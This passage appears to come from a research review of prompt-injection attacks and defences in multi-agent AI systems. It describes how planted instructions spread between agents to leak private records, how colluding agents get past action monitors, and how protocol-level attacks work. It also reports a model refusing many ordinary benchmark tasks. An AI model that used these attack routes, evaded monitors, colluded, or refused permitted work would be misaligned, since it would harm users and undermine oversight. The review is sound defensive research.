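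The low rate for Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite probably doesn't mean it resists attacks well either. It completed only 27.8% of the ordinary tasks, so it may often have failed to carry out the attacker's instructions for the same reasons.

### What the protection costs

The researchers also measured how many ordinary tasks the agents completed without an attack. They used MultiAgentDojo and AssetOpsBench, a set of industrial maintenance tasks. They excluded 29 AssetOpsBench tasks that were impossible to complete as written, leaving 112.

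| Model | MultiAgentDojo: no CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL | AssetOpsBench: no CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 69.1% | 53.6% | 52.6% | 88.4% | 67.0% | 67.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 86.6% | 73.2% | 66.0% | 87.5% | 82.1% | 79.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.4% | 38.1% | 24.7% | 81.2% | 64.3% | 48.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.3% | 42.3% | 26.8% | 75.9% | 55.4% | 50.9% |
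| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 27.8% | 13.4% | 7.2% | 64.3% | 20.5% | 26.8% |

Most of the reduction in completed tasks comes from using CaMeL at all, and the joint protocol usually adds a smaller reduction. Peters-Gill and colleagues call the total reduction modest for the strongest models, which seems generous. With multi-CaMeL, GPT-5.5 lost about a quarter of the MultiAgentDojo tasks it could otherwise do, and Fable 5 lost almost as large a share of its AssetOpsBench tasks. GPT-4.1 lost more than two-thirds of its MultiAgentDojo tasks.

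Fable 5's MultiAgentDojo scores are hard to interpret because it refused 52 of the 97 ordinary tasks. That count apparently includes every task it refused in at least one of the three set-ups. The researchers suspect that it recognised a well-known security test. On the other 45 tasks, it scored 91.1% without CaMeL and 84.4% with either version of it.

Most failures happened because the planner had to commit to a program before seeing any data. An ordinary agent can add a step when it finds it needs one, but a CaMeL agent can do so only if its planner anticipated the need. In some AssetOpsBench runs, a specialist couldn't find data for the requested machine or dates and returned data for something similar. The orchestrator's program then used it as if it were the requested data.

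Planning ahead can also make a completed task less useful than its score suggests. In one task, the user wanted the agents to read two people's websites and send each person feedback. Under multi-CaMeL, the orchestrator's planner wrote compliments about the websites before any agent had visited them. Peters-Gill and colleagues present this run as a success.

CaMeL may reduce performance more in other settings. Garby and colleagues report that turning on its policy checks, which the multi-agent tests left off, halved the number of banking tasks it completed in AgentDojo. When Foerster and colleagues adapted CaMeL for agents that operate a computer through its screen, the average plan needed about 40 branches, compared with four in AgentDojo. Their agents kept at most 57% of the performance of leading models without the defence.

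### Whether 0.2% is close enough to zero

A builder could reasonably object that protecting each agent already removes about 98% of successful attacks, leaving only about nine successes in 4,745 attempts (0.2%). Using the joint protocol to prevent those nine would reduce the share of ordinary tasks that a system running GPT-4.1 completes by another 13 percentage points.

The difference between 0.2% and zero is unlikely to be chance. If the two versions were equally secure, all nine successful attacks would be against the version without the joint protocol only about one time in 500. More importantly, all nine were cases of boundary laundering, which multi-CaMeL is designed to prevent.

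The 0.2% figure is also a poor guide to what a determined attacker could achieve. MultiAgentDojo reuses attackers' goals from a benchmark for single agents, and many of its tasks may never put untrusted text into a request to another agent. An attacker who knew about the weakness would look for tasks that do. In the applicant system, every request for a summary creates this opportunity. Peters-Gill and colleagues don't report how often that attack works, but there is no reason to expect the benchmark's average to apply.

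Similarly, Willison calls catching 99% of attacks "a failing grade" in security because attackers will search for the remaining 1%. Protecting each agent may still be enough when a successful attack would do little harm, or when agents send one another only fixed requests. For a system that sends private records, the joint protocol's main advantage is that it closes a known route by design. The measured rate of 0.0% is much weaker evidence, since GPT-5.5 also scored 0.0% with no defence.

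### Pieces that are harmless alone

In boundary laundering, somebody could in principle recognise the hostile instruction in the database. *Conjunctive Prompt Attacks in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Arif, Lou and Zheng, 2026) studies attacks that contain no single suspicious instruction. The attacker puts one piece of text in the user's request and hides another in the standing instructions of one agent, such as one from an outside supplier. Each piece is meant to look harmless, and the attack is meant to work only when the system sends the first piece to the agent that contains the second.

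The researchers tested four conditions: neither piece, each piece alone, and both together. They ran 50 trials per configuration on three small models (Gemma 2B, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B), with the agents arranged in a star, a chain or a more complex network. With both pieces present, the attack succeeded in 23% to 33% of trials on average, depending on the model. After the researchers optimised the attack, the averages rose to between 60% and 65%.

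Arif and colleagues report that neither piece has much effect alone. But their detailed results for the optimised attack seem to include success rates of 20% to 50% with only the hidden piece. If so, combining the pieces amplified an existing failure in those cases rather than creating a new one, and a careful test of the supplier's agent alone might reveal the problem.

The attacker in this study is also unusually powerful, controlling both the user's request and part of an agent. The optimisation adjusted how strongly the system favoured sending the relevant text to the compromised agent, which a real attacker might not be able to do. An attack counted as successful if the agent produced a particular marker, so the experiment showed that the pieces can activate each other but did not measure actual harm.

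Still, the study exposes a weakness in filters that check one message at a time. Several versions of Llama Guard, a family of models that detect unsafe text, caught some of the original attacks but did much worse against the optimised ones. Multi-CaMeL might not help either, because it trusts the user's request and the agents' instructions, where this attacker hides the two pieces.

### Other ways to guard the hand-offs

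ControlValve, a defence by Jha and colleagues, restricts control flow without requiring a complete program in advance. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (Villa, Kohno and colleagues, 2026) describes its two stages. Before the task starts, a language model uses trusted information to draw up a graph of which agents may call which, with a rule for each permitted call. During the task, ordinary software checks every action against the graph, and then a language model judges whether the action also follows the rule.

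The graph is guaranteed to block any call it doesn't include, but whether a call it does include is blocked depends on the rule and the judge. In the applicant example, the orchestrator must be able to call the messaging agent. If the graph allows that agent to send only Slack messages, the software will block the email. If it also allows emails, the judge has to notice that this one doesn't belong. Villa and colleagues warn that the model may write rules that are too loose, leaving a gap that lasts for the rest of the task.

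Paul and Nandy (2026), in *Beyond Single-Model Injection*, combined four measures in a system of six agents that analysed financial documents:

- **Signed messages:** each message carries a cryptographic signature and a record of which agents contributed to it.
- **Checks at each agent's boundary:** software checks the format and length of every message, and a classifier looks for instructions hidden in data.
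- **Tools limited by role:** an agent can't use a tool outside its job, even if an attacker controls it.
- **Anomaly detection:** a separate monitor looks for unusual communication between agents.

The researchers tested 14 types of attack, with 50 versions of each, on GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B. For each type, they reported the highest success rate among the three models. The last column below averages these rates across the 14 types.

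| Defence | Typed by the user | In tool results | In messages between agents | Through the orchestrator's coordination | All types |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions in prompts only | 19% | 43% | 31% | 28% | 31% |
| Signed messages | 19% | 43% | 2.8% | 18% | 21% |
| Boundary checks | 8.4% | 9.5% | 31% | 22% | 18% |
| Tools limited by role | 19% | 34% | 31% | 16% | 26% |
| Anomaly detection | 14% | 38% | 24% | 4.5% | 22% |
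| All four | 3.8% | 4.6% | 1.2% | 3.4% | 3.2% |

Paul and Nandy report that the four measures together reduced the overall success rate of attacks from 31.2% to 4.2%. Averaging the first row of their table gives 31.2%, but averaging the last row the same way gives about 3.2%, so one of their figures may be wrong. Either way, the combination did far better than any one measure. Signing messages, for example, almost eliminated attacks between agents but did nothing about hostile text in tool results.

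It is a little surprising that signing worked, because an honest agent that passes on a planted instruction will sign that message too. The record of contributors presumably explains part of the success. *Who Speaks, Who Authorizes, Who Acts?* (2026) identifies the same limit of signing. If every protected action goes through a trusted check, the system can reject all invalid proofs, but a compromised agent can still sign a false claim that satisfies the rules.

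The four measures added only 225 milliseconds to a workflow that took 4.8 seconds, and the boundary classifier wrongly flagged 2.3% of harmless content. Paul and Nandy don't report how many ordinary tasks the system completed, so we can't tell whether these measures interfere with ordinary work less than multi-CaMeL does. They also tested a fixed set of attacks on models that are now old, and they expect that attacks adapted to the defences could do better.

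### What a defence claim has to state

A claim that a defence "reduces attacks by 87%" omits most of what a builder needs to know. Yang and colleagues list five things a claim about a multi-agent defence should specify. The table applies them to the two defences with measured results for several agents.

| The claim should state | Multi-CaMeL | Paul and Nandy's measures |
|---|---|---|
| Which path to harm it blocks | Untrusted text entering another agent's instructions | Injection through users, tools, other agents and the orchestrator |
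| What it can observe | The origin of each value in an agent's program | Messages, tool results and communication patterns |
| When it acts | Before each call to a tool or agent | Mostly before delivery or tool use, with a monitor running alongside |
| What it trusts | The user, the tools and their descriptions, the agents' own instructions, and the interpreter | The signing keys, the classifier, the assigned roles and the monitor |
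| How the system recovers | It only prevents attacks | It quarantines unsigned messages but doesn't repair damage |

Multi-CaMeL could block every instruction planted in the database and still fail to stop a dishonest database agent from leaving out an applicant. Paul and Nandy's monitor runs in parallel with the agents, so its warning may arrive after a message has been delivered.

Rewording also remains a problem for defences that track provenance. *AGATE* (2026) describes one that checks both who authorised an action and where its content came from. Its checks worked less well when an agent rewrote a value or had a legitimate reason to reuse outside content. Both conditions hold when the orchestrator summarises the applicants' records for Julie.

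*AGATE* also describes a ledger of actions and their effects, which investigators can use to reconstruct what happened. In the applicant system, such a record could help the company find out whose details had leaked and which other agents had received the planted text.

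## What current benchmarks test

A security benchmark is a shared set of tests for comparing agents or defences under the same conditions. Each test has five parts. In the applicant example, the task is to send Julie a summary, and the system consists of the orchestrator, the database agent and the messaging agent. The adversary is a candidate who plants an instruction in an application. After the run, one check tests for harm, such as an email to an outside address, and another confirms that Julie received a complete summary. Without the second check, a system that refused every request would get a perfect score.

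### AgentDojo, the single-agent model

Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *AgentDojo*, built a benchmark that much later work extends. It tests one agent at a time in simulated versions of an office workspace, Slack, a travel agency and a bank. There are 97 ordinary tasks and 27 attacker goals, such as sending a security code to an outsider. Pairing every task with every goal in the same setting gives the number of attack cases:

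40 × 6 + 21 × 5 + 20 × 7 + 16 × 9 = 629

AgentDojo (Debenedetti et al.) places the attacker's text where a stranger could plausibly have written it, such as in an email. Short programs then check the simulated accounts to see whether, for example, money has moved. The benchmark does not use a language model as the judge, because text that hijacks the agent might hijack the judge too. It reports how many tasks the agent completes without an attack, how many it completes correctly during one, and how often the attacker's goal is met.

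In June 2024, no model completed more than 66% of AgentDojo's ordinary tasks, and attacks succeeded in less than 25% of cases against the best agents. More capable models tended to be easier to attack, possibly because weaker ones often failed to carry out the attacker's instructions. These scores are out of date, but the benchmark is still in use. *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) describes running it on 13 models from six providers, and MultiAgentDojo divides its tasks among several agents. *StepGuard* (2026) describes a newer benchmark, AgentDyn, which has longer tasks and includes some helpful instructions from third parties, so an agent can't do well by ignoring everything that outsiders write.

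### Benchmarks with several agents

*TAMAS* (Kavathekar, Jain et al., 2025) compares three ways of arranging a team of agents. *ACIArena* (An, Li et al., 2026) tests how one hostile agent or message affects six existing multi-agent systems, and *A2ASecBench* (Li, Chu et al., 2026) tests attacks on the A2A protocol. Three benchmarks from autumn 2026 use newer models. *DUMA-Bench* (Aleksandrov, Kochnev et al., 2026) adds a simulated user who takes part while the agent works. *ORBIT* (Hagag, Anderson et al., 2026) lets researchers change the number of agents, the threat or the defence while keeping everything else the same. *Agent-Canary-Mas* (Liu, Gai et al., 2026) follows attacks on three protocols through to the end of a task.

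| Benchmark | Size | Models | Adversary | What counts as a successful attack | Check on ordinary work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo (June 2024) | 97 tasks, 629 attack cases | Ten, including GPT-4o | Planted text | The simulated accounts show the attacker's goal was met | Same tasks with and without attacks |
| TAMAS (November 2025) | 300 attacks, 100 harmless tasks | Ten, from GPT-4 to Qwen3-32B | User, planted text or hostile agents | An attack tool runs, or a model judges that the attack worked | Separate harmless tasks |
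| A2ASecBench (2026) | Six attacks, three domains | Mainly Gemini 2.5 Flash | User or outside agent | Differs by attack | Reported for one attack |
| ACIArena (April 2026) | 1,356 cases, 28 attacks | GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Qwen2.5-7B | Altered input, agent or message | The final answer serves the attacker | Same tasks with and without attacks |
| DUMA-Bench (September 2026) | 35 tasks, eight domains | 14, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 | Mostly planted text and misleading tools | Any of the task's checks fails | No separate score |
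| ORBIT (September 2026) | Five scenario families, about 90 conditions tested | Seven, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 | User, hostile agent or colluding agents | Any agent carries out a harmful action | Harmless runs of the same system |
| Agent-Canary-Mas (October 2026) | 975 pairs of hostile and harmless runs | MiniMax-M3, GLM-5.2, GPT-5.6 Terra | One agent with ordinary permissions | Scored twice: at the hand-off and in the task's outcome | Both runs finish, correctly or not |

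### What the arrangement of agents changes

TAMAS has a team of four agents in each of five domains: education, law, finance, healthcare and news. In some attacks, the user's request contains a malicious instruction or falsely claims someone's authority. In others, a tool returns planted text, or hostile agents produce nonsense, collude or contradict one another. The teams either work under an orchestrator, take turns in a fixed order, or decide among themselves who acts next. Averaged over the ten models, these were the attack success rates in the AutoGen framework in 2025:

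| Attack | Orchestrator | Fixed order | Agents choose who is next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious instruction in the request | 82% | 79% | 68% |
| False claim of authority | 78% | 80% | 82% |
| Planted text in a tool's output | 27% | 56% | 52% |
| One agent producing nonsense or errors | 44% | 47% | 47% |
| Colluding agents | 4% | 13% | 3% |
| Contradicting agents | 10% | 23% | 14% |

The orchestrator helped against planted text but not against a malicious request from the user. The low rates for collusion don't mean that the agents behaved safely. With an orchestrator, none refused, and in 88% to 98% of attempts, depending on the model, the agents tried and failed. Kavathekar and colleagues also note that in several cases only one of the two colluding agents did its part, which lowered the score.

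They combine safety S and performance on harmless tasks U into one number, which matches the harmonic mean:

2SU / (S + U)

This score is low if either part is low, but the averages can still mislead. Kavathekar and colleagues report that teams built with CrewAI were safer than those built with AutoGen. For teams with an orchestrator, that difference depends entirely on Llama 3.1 8B, which refused unusually often in CrewAI. The other six models tested in both frameworks have an average safety score of 30.5 in CrewAI and 30.9 in AutoGen. The main limitation of TAMAS is that it never gives the same job to a single agent, so it can't show whether using a team made the results worse.

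ACIArena has the same limitation, but its results show more clearly how incompetence can be mistaken for safety. Its tasks are difficult questions in mathematics, coding, science and medicine. With GPT-4o mini, attackers never managed to hijack the CAMEL system on medical questions, but CAMEL answered only 7% of those questions correctly even when it wasn't attacked. CAMEL was probably too weak to follow the attacker's instructions. On coding tasks, hijacking succeeded every time against MetaGPT and LLM Debate, a system in which agents argue over an answer.

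An and colleagues also found that topology, the pattern of connections between agents, did not reliably predict security on its own. When they changed only the agents' roles, one attack went from nearly always succeeding to mostly failing. Systems with a critic, an agent that reviews the others' work, were generally more secure.

Defences that reduced one kind of attack sometimes made another more successful. Repeating the user's task to MetaGPT's agents reduced hijacking on coding tasks from 79% to 10% but raised data theft from 60% to 72%. An and colleagues attribute the increase to the request for data being built into the legitimate task, so that repeating the task reinforces the request. Their defence, which after each step removes everything the task doesn't need, cut MetaGPT's hijacking rate to zero and data theft to 10%. It also lowered the share of tasks MetaGPT completed when not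 under attack from 58% to 44%.

ACIArena measures attack success only from the system's final answer, so it would miss private data that agents pass to one another but leave out of that answer. AgentLeak found that such leaks are common. ACIArena also doesn't cover newer models such as GPT-5, because they were too expensive to test.

Unlike these two benchmarks, ORBIT compares a multi-agent system with a single agent. When users asked for harmful actions in a web browser, a single agent running Qwen3-235B carried them out in 17% of cases, and an orchestrator with specialist agents did so in 36%. The 95% confidence interval for the increase is 7 to 31 percentage points.

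This is fairly good evidence that dividing the work can increase risk, but the increase could occur without the agents influencing one another. ORBIT counts an attack as successful if any agent carries out a harmful action. If two agents each did so 17% of the time, independently, at least one would do so in 1 − 0.83² ≈ 31% of cases. Giving the request to more agents could alone explain much of the increase.

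Hagag and colleagues then tested four defences on coding teams, using 50 attacks of each kind. In these runs, either one agent was hostile or two were colluding:

| Defence | One hostile agent | Colluding pair |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72% | 30% |
| Security instructions in the prompt | 64% | 40% |
| Monitor that judges each action | 12% | 30% |
| Guardian that also sees past actions | 12% | 34% |
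| Separate models for planning and for reading untrusted content | 48% | 24% |

The monitor and guardian worked well against a lone hostile agent but had no measurable effect on the colluding pair, whose actions could each look harmless. The differences between defences in the last column are small enough to be due to chance. The monitor wrongly blocked at least one action in 28% of harmless tasks, though the agents usually recovered by trying again. Separating planning from reading lowered the team's solve rate on coding issues by 9 percentage points.

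A language model judged most outcomes in ORBIT and agreed with a human on 91 of 100 sampled cases. The more serious limitation is that the attacks follow fixed templates. Hagag and colleagues say this probably makes the defences look better than they are. The contests by Jain and colleagues, in which attackers could revise their attempts, support this view.

### What happens when the user takes part

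In DUMA-Bench, one agent handles jobs such as answering support tickets or running a marketing campaign. Aleksandrov and colleagues tested each model with and without a user simulated by GPT-4o mini, who talks to the agent over several turns. The user is usually an ordinary customer or employee, and most of the hostile content comes from documents, colleagues' notes or misleading tools.

The attack success rate rose from 26.9% without a user to 41.1% with one. The largest increase, from 2% to 62%, was in tasks where someone tries to get the agent to send phishing messages. In tasks where the agent searches a mailbox containing a hostile email, the rate barely changed (61% and 58%).

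GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano account for much of the overall increase. GPT-5's rate went from 26% to 65%, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's went from 5% to 9%. Without the GPT-5 family, the average rises only from 26.6% to 32.6%. Aleksandrov and colleagues ran the GPT-5 models at their lowest reasoning setting, so these scores may not apply to normal use.

DUMA-Bench's attack success rate is the share of runs that fail at least one check. Some of its 35 tasks are legitimate requests, such as exporting data with an approved tool, and some checks require an action instead of forbidding one. An agent's failure to complete a legitimate request could therefore count as a successful attack. Adding the user also raised the median run length from 8 messages to 16, which gave agents more chances to fail for any reason.

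DUMA-Bench also covers groups of agents less than the term "multi-agent" in its full title might suggest. Only one of its eight domains is explicitly about manipulation between agents, and that domain uses notes in a support ticket to represent the hostile colleague. Attacks in that domain succeeded in 4% of runs without a user and 25% of runs with one.

### Attacks through the protocol

The six attacks in A2ASecBench exploit the way agents advertise themselves, manage tasks and exchange files. In one, an agent advertises harmless abilities but has hidden ones. In another, a task keeps agents in a loop until the system times out. Li and colleagues tested the attacks on a host agent and three remote agents adapted from the A2A project's demonstration code. Five of the six attacks succeeded every time in travel, healthcare and finance.

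The sixth attack tested whether an agent could pick another agent's genuine card from among ten imitations. The models failed about 82% of the time, only slightly better than the 91% expected from choosing at random among the eleven cards. This result reflects the limits of the cards at least as much as those of the models. A2A's signatures should help an agent recognise a genuine card, but they can't show whether the card's owner has hidden abilities.

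The perfect scores also need careful interpretation, because an attack that hides a script in a file counts as successful once the file reaches the requesting agent, whether or not the script ever runs. The demonstration code probably had few of the protections a company would add. Li and colleagues also tested four of the attacks with a commercial-grade filter, NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails, in front of the system. The filter reduced the success rate of attempts to fetch internal data to between 23% and 48%, but the endless loops still succeeded 66% to 73% of the time and the other two attacks at least 85% of the time.

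### Where the results seem to disagree

Agent-Canary-Mas helps show how much A2ASecBench's perfect scores depend on the definition of success. In one of its tasks, a coordinator asks a payment service whether a batch of payments has been approved. The attack succeeds locally if the coordinator picks the wrong service, but it has a real consequence only if the agent that handles payments then accepts the answer and acts differently as a result.

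In Agent-Canary-Mas, local success was often 90% or higher, much as in A2ASecBench. But the share of those successes that changed the outcome ranged from 7.1% to 100%, depending on the protocol, the model and the kind of attack. When GPT-5.6 Terra was tested with attacks on A2A's message routing, local success was 96.9%, and 72.5% of those successes changed the outcome. A builder who saw only the local score would overestimate the harm from some attacks but not others. Agent-Canary-Mas also has its own weakness in measuring ordinary work, because its completion rate includes runs that finish with a wrong answer.

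TAMAS and ORBIT measure an orchestrator's effect on safety against different baselines, so their opposite results don't necessarily conflict. TAMAS compares teams with other teams, and found that an orchestrator roughly halved the success of planted text. ORBIT compares a team with a single agent, and found that adding an orchestrator doubled the rate of harmful actions. ORBIT's result also concerns harmful requests from a user, and TAMAS found no benefit from an orchestrator for those either.

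The gap on collusion, 4% in TAMAS against 30% in ORBIT, is harder to explain. The definitions could explain part of it, because TAMAS lowers the score when one colluder fails, while ORBIT requires only one agent to act. But ORBIT's agents also ran on a newer model, which may have been better at carrying out the plan.

GPT-5's 65% in DUMA-Bench and GPT-5.5's resistance to all 949 attacks in MultiAgentDojo come from tests with different models, reasoning settings, attacks and definitions of success. The published scores don't show how much each difference contributed to the apparent conflict between the results.

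### Which views the benchmarks can test

The differences between models are the best evidence for hardening the agent. On ORBIT's harmful browser requests, a single undefended agent running Claude Sonnet 4.6 never complied, while one running Llama 70B complied 27% of the time. Hagag and colleagues found no other factor that mattered as much as the choice of model. AgentDojo and DUMA-Bench can measure progress in hardening agents, but they can't refute the view that interactions between agents add risk, because neither compares one agent with several.

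*Towards Unifying Quantitative Security Benchmarking for Multi Agent Systems (2025)* proposed combining single-agent tests with tests of agents in a chain. Among the benchmarks in the table above, only ORBIT reports a comparison between the two. Its browser result supports the view that the risk lies in interactions between agents, though it covers only one model and one kind of threat. TAMAS and ACIArena can show that one arrangement of agents is safer than another, which is weaker support for the same view.

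Controls outside the model mainly target planted text, so attacks that use it would be the most useful test. AgentDojo provides this test for one agent. ORBIT can also run such attacks, but its main results leave them out. Its modest score for separating planning from reading is therefore not a fair test of that control, because an agent that is hostile from the start doesn't need to be fooled by anything it reads. Agent-Canary-Mas reports a more relevant result for a guard that checks whether a message has the authority for its proposed use. On finance tasks, the guard cut the attacks' local success from 86.1% to 53.8%, and the share of successes with consequences from 65.5% to 31.2%. These are large reductions but far from a guarantee, partly because the guard relies on a language model to decide unclear cases.

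ORBIT's monitor provides evidence that other agents can catch a hostile member, but only if that member acts alone. ACIArena can't test how many hostile members a group can withstand because it never includes more than one. TAMAS includes colluders, but two in a team of four exceed the Byzantine limit, which requires that fewer than a third of members be hostile.

### Workflows that are missing

Coding assistants already start new worker agents during a task. ORBIT resembles this in having several agents fix issues in the same code, but the team is set before the run begins. Yang and colleagues found fixed teams in 42 of the 44 evaluations they audited. A benchmark with a fixed team can't show whether a new worker inherits a hostile instruction or more permissions than it needs.

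None of these benchmarks reproduces an accidental workflow like the one between Google's triage agent and its privileged agent. DUMA-Bench's notes from colleagues come closest, but researchers wrote them in advance, so the benchmark doesn't test whether an attacker can manipulate a second agent into writing one.

Current benchmarks only partly cover dealings between companies. *ConVerse* (Gomaa, Salem and Abdelnabi) tests a personal assistant that talks to outside travel, property and insurance agents, using 611 privacy attacks and 253 security attacks. CalBench and AgentLeak also measure what agents disclose to one another. But in all of these tests, one research team runs both sides. In Agent-Canary-Mas, every agent in a run even uses the same model. Real partners would have their own models, rules and logs, and could change any of them without notice.

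The benchmarks also run for minutes or hours, while a company's agents may build up months of saved notes and working relationships. The six agents that relayed Microsoft Research's hostile message had weeks of history, but no benchmark in the table tests whether such a history makes agents more trusting or more careful.

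## What an evaluation should measure

Most tests of multi-agent security show that a system can fail. Far fewer show whether the agents' cooperation contributed to the failure, which a company needs to know before it splits a job among several agents. Yang and colleagues audited the 44 works in their survey whose main purpose is to evaluate the security of these systems. Of these, 42 test an attack or a failure, and 16 of those 42 also test a defence.

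### What a success rate counts

Thirteen of the 44 works calculate their own attack success rate, and the definitions differ. Yang and colleagues warn that a 60% rate in one benchmark may measure a different event from a 60% rate in another, so nobody can rank or average the two.

The definition matters a lot. In a hypothetical example, a tester plants a hostile instruction in the applicant database, runs the workflow 200 times, and records how far the instruction gets each time.

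| Stage | Runs | Share of all runs | Share of runs that reached the previous stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| The database agent accepts the instruction | 120 | 60% | 60% |
| It hands the instruction on to the orchestrator | 60 | 30% | 50% |
| The instruction reaches the messaging agent | 30 | 15% | 50% |
| The messaging agent emails the records to an outsider | 12 | 6% | 40% |

The attack success rate depends on which runs are counted. It is 6% of all runs, 10% of those in which the database agent accepted the instruction, and 40% of those in which the instruction reached the messaging agent. The 6% matters most to the company because it estimates how often an attempt ends in a leak. The 40% should concern whoever maintains the messaging agent, although it rests on only 30 runs. Its 95% interval, the range of true rates reasonably compatible with the result, is 25% to 58%, compared with 3.5%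 to 10.2% for the 6% figure.

Results for each stage also show what the system's safety depends on. Another system could have the same overall rate of 6% if its database agent accepted the instruction in only 12 of 200 runs but nothing stopped it afterwards. If the attacker then found a wording that the database agent always accepts, and the later agents behaved as before, the rate would rise to 10% in the original system and to 100% in the other one.

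Yang and colleagues recommend that testers state whether they measure success per message, per agent or per run, define the event they count, and measure the stages between the attacker's entry and the harm. Which stages to measure depends on the attack. The first two recommendations take almost no effort. Measuring stages is harder because some require judgment. A program can check whether an email left the company, but someone has to decide whether an agent "accepted" an instruction.

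Hagag and colleagues gave this job to a language model in ORBIT. It scores each agent 0 if the agent refused, 0.5 if it planned harmful steps without taking them, and 1 if it acted. The average over all n agents is the "propagation depth":

PD = (C₁ + C₂ + … + Cₙ) / n

If one agent in a team of four acts, another only plans and two refuse, the depth is 0.375, but the run still counts in full as a successful attack. The judging model's verdicts matched on 95.4% of the decisions it scored twice, and a different model's verdicts matched its verdicts on 92.5%.

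Even a fairly accurate judge can distort a low rate. If a judge wrongly flagged 5% of the harmless runs in the invented example, it would add about nine false leaks to the twelve real ones, and the measured rate would be nearly 11% instead of 6%. Testers should therefore use a program to check the final harm wherever they can, and use the judge only for the stages in between.

### Whether working together made it worse

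Of the 21 audited works on attacks that could also work on a single agent, only six tested a single agent. The other 15 attacked one multi-agent system or compared several, so their results can't show whether a single agent would have failed just as often.

In 36 works, some of which also belong to the 21, the attack has no meaningful single-agent version. For example, an agent can't collude with itself. Yang and colleagues say that tests of these attacks should keep the group and vary the relation between its members. One of the audited works does this by removing or masking the links between agents. Twelve of the 36 works include such a comparison.

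In the example, the tester now builds a matched single agent. It runs on the same model, has both the database query and email tools, and gets the same task with the same planted instruction. The table shows two possible results.

| | Three agents | Single agent | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent leaks in 10 of 200 runs | 6% (3.5% to 10.2%) | 5% (2.7% to 9.0%) | +1 (−3.7 to +5.8) |
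| Single agent leaks in 2 of 200 runs | 6% (3.5% to 10.2%) | 1% (0.3% to 3.6%) | +5 (+1.4 to +9.3) |

With 10 leaks, the tester can say only that the experiment found no clear difference. This result does not show that the failure is inherited, because the interval runs from the team being almost six points worse to almost four points better. Reliably detecting a true difference between 5% and 6% would take about 8,000 runs of each system. Few companies would pay for that many runs or need them, since a one-point difference is unlikely to determine how they build the system.

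Two leaks are good evidence that dividing the work made the leak more likely, though the size of the effect is uncertain. The failure looks amplified rather than composition-induced because the single agent also leaked. Even a single agent that never leaked in 200 runs could have a true leak rate of up to 1.9%, so no experiment of this size can prove that a failure *only* occurs in a team. The comparison also doesn't show why the team did worse. More agents may have read the instruction, or the messaging agent may have lacked the context that would have made it suspicious.

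Running both systems on the same tasks makes the comparison more precise. Hagag and colleagues did this where they could, and calculated their intervals from the difference on each task. It can also reveal effects that cancel out in the totals. If the team's 12 leaks and the single agent's 10 came from different tasks, and the same pattern appeared when the tester repeated those tasks, dividing the work would be protecting some tasks and exposing others.

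One objection is that the matched agent is an artificial baseline that nobody should build, because a careful company would not let one agent both read strangers' applications and send email. The attack may also fit one system better than the other. A fake error message written to mislead an orchestrator may do nothing to an agent without one, and the team would then look worse partly because the attacker designed the attack for it.

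The tester can reduce this bias by spending equal effort adapting the attack to each system. Adding a comparison that keeps all three agents and changes only one link also helps. If both comparisons support the same conclusion, the choice of baseline matters less. If they don't, the report should give both results, since they measure different things.

### Tracing the harm to one message

Twenty of the 44 works examined full records of each run, and another 20 examined the agents' messages or actions. A full record may show that one agent received hostile text, another updated its memory and a third used a tool, without showing that any of these events led to the next. Yang and colleagues found that only one of the 20 works with full records, Agent-BOM, reported an explicit graph of which events depended on which.

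One recommendation is that anyone who makes a claim about spread, responsibility or where to place a defence should draw a graph from the first event the attacker influenced to a confirmed harm. The graph includes the messages, memory entries, tool results and delegation decisions in between, with connections showing where data, control or authority passed from one to another.

Ordinary software can record which texts went into a model's input, but not which of them caused its output. The graph therefore shows possible causes, which the tester has to check by replaying the run with something changed.

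Suppose the tester picks one of the 12 runs that ended in a leak and suspects that the orchestrator's order to the messaging agent caused it. The tester restores every agent, file and memory to its state just before that order and replays the rest of the run 100 times. The tester leaves the order unchanged in 50 replays and, in the other 50, replaces only the planted instruction with neutral text of the same length.

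If 40 of the unchanged replays leak and only two of the edited ones do, the planted instruction in that order caused most of the leaks from that point on. If 38 of the edited replays also leak, the messaging agent can leak without that copy of the instruction, perhaps because it has read another copy in a shared memory.

The unchanged replays are essential because models don't behave the same way every time. When Jain and colleagues replayed successful attack messages in sequence against the same models, only 67% of the replays succeeded. If a tester deleted a message from such a sequence, replayed it once and saw no harm, the deletion may not be the reason, since about one in three unchanged replays also failed.

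Deleting the whole order would also prove little, because the messaging agent would then have no reason to send anything. If the instruction is in both the order and shared memory, and either copy is enough, removing only one changes nothing. A tester who removes each copy separately might wrongly conclude that neither route matters, so the experiment needs a condition that removes both.

Removing a link between agents for whole runs shows how much that connection contributes across many attacks. This test is less precise because, without the link, the agents may fail at the task or find another way to reach each other. The tester therefore has to check that they can still do the work.

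Saved transcripts preserve an attack but not the model it succeeded against. Jain and colleagues point out that providers can change their models and default settings over time, so a replay months later may test a different system.

### Results that others can use

Of the 44 works, 39 compare at least two conditions, but most of these comparisons can't be applied to another system. Some works also leave out basic facts. Thirty-eight describe which agents could communicate, 32 give information about the models, and only 18 state exactly how many agents there were.

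Yang and colleagues want each run to record the model, the settings, the state of the environment and the version of the program that decided whether the attack worked. Recording these is mostly a matter of discipline, but making benchmarks interchangeable is harder. For example, ACIArena and A2ASecBench both let other researchers add components, but their tasks, records and success checks use different formats. Anyone who moves an attack from one to the other has to write an adapter and show that it hasn't changed the result.

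The hardest gap to close is testing systems whose members change. Only two of the 44 evaluations let membership change, and in both the system could start just a limited number of new agents, all under one administrator. Yang and colleagues recommend tests with agents that different parties manage, covering how an agent is found and admitted, how trust in it changes, and whether its access ends when it leaves.

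A test involving several companies needs participants willing to have their agents attacked, and its results are hard to repeat if one company updates its model partway through. Separate teams within one laboratory could run the agents instead, without sharing prompts or logs. This would cover some of the technical problems but not the legal and commercial ones.

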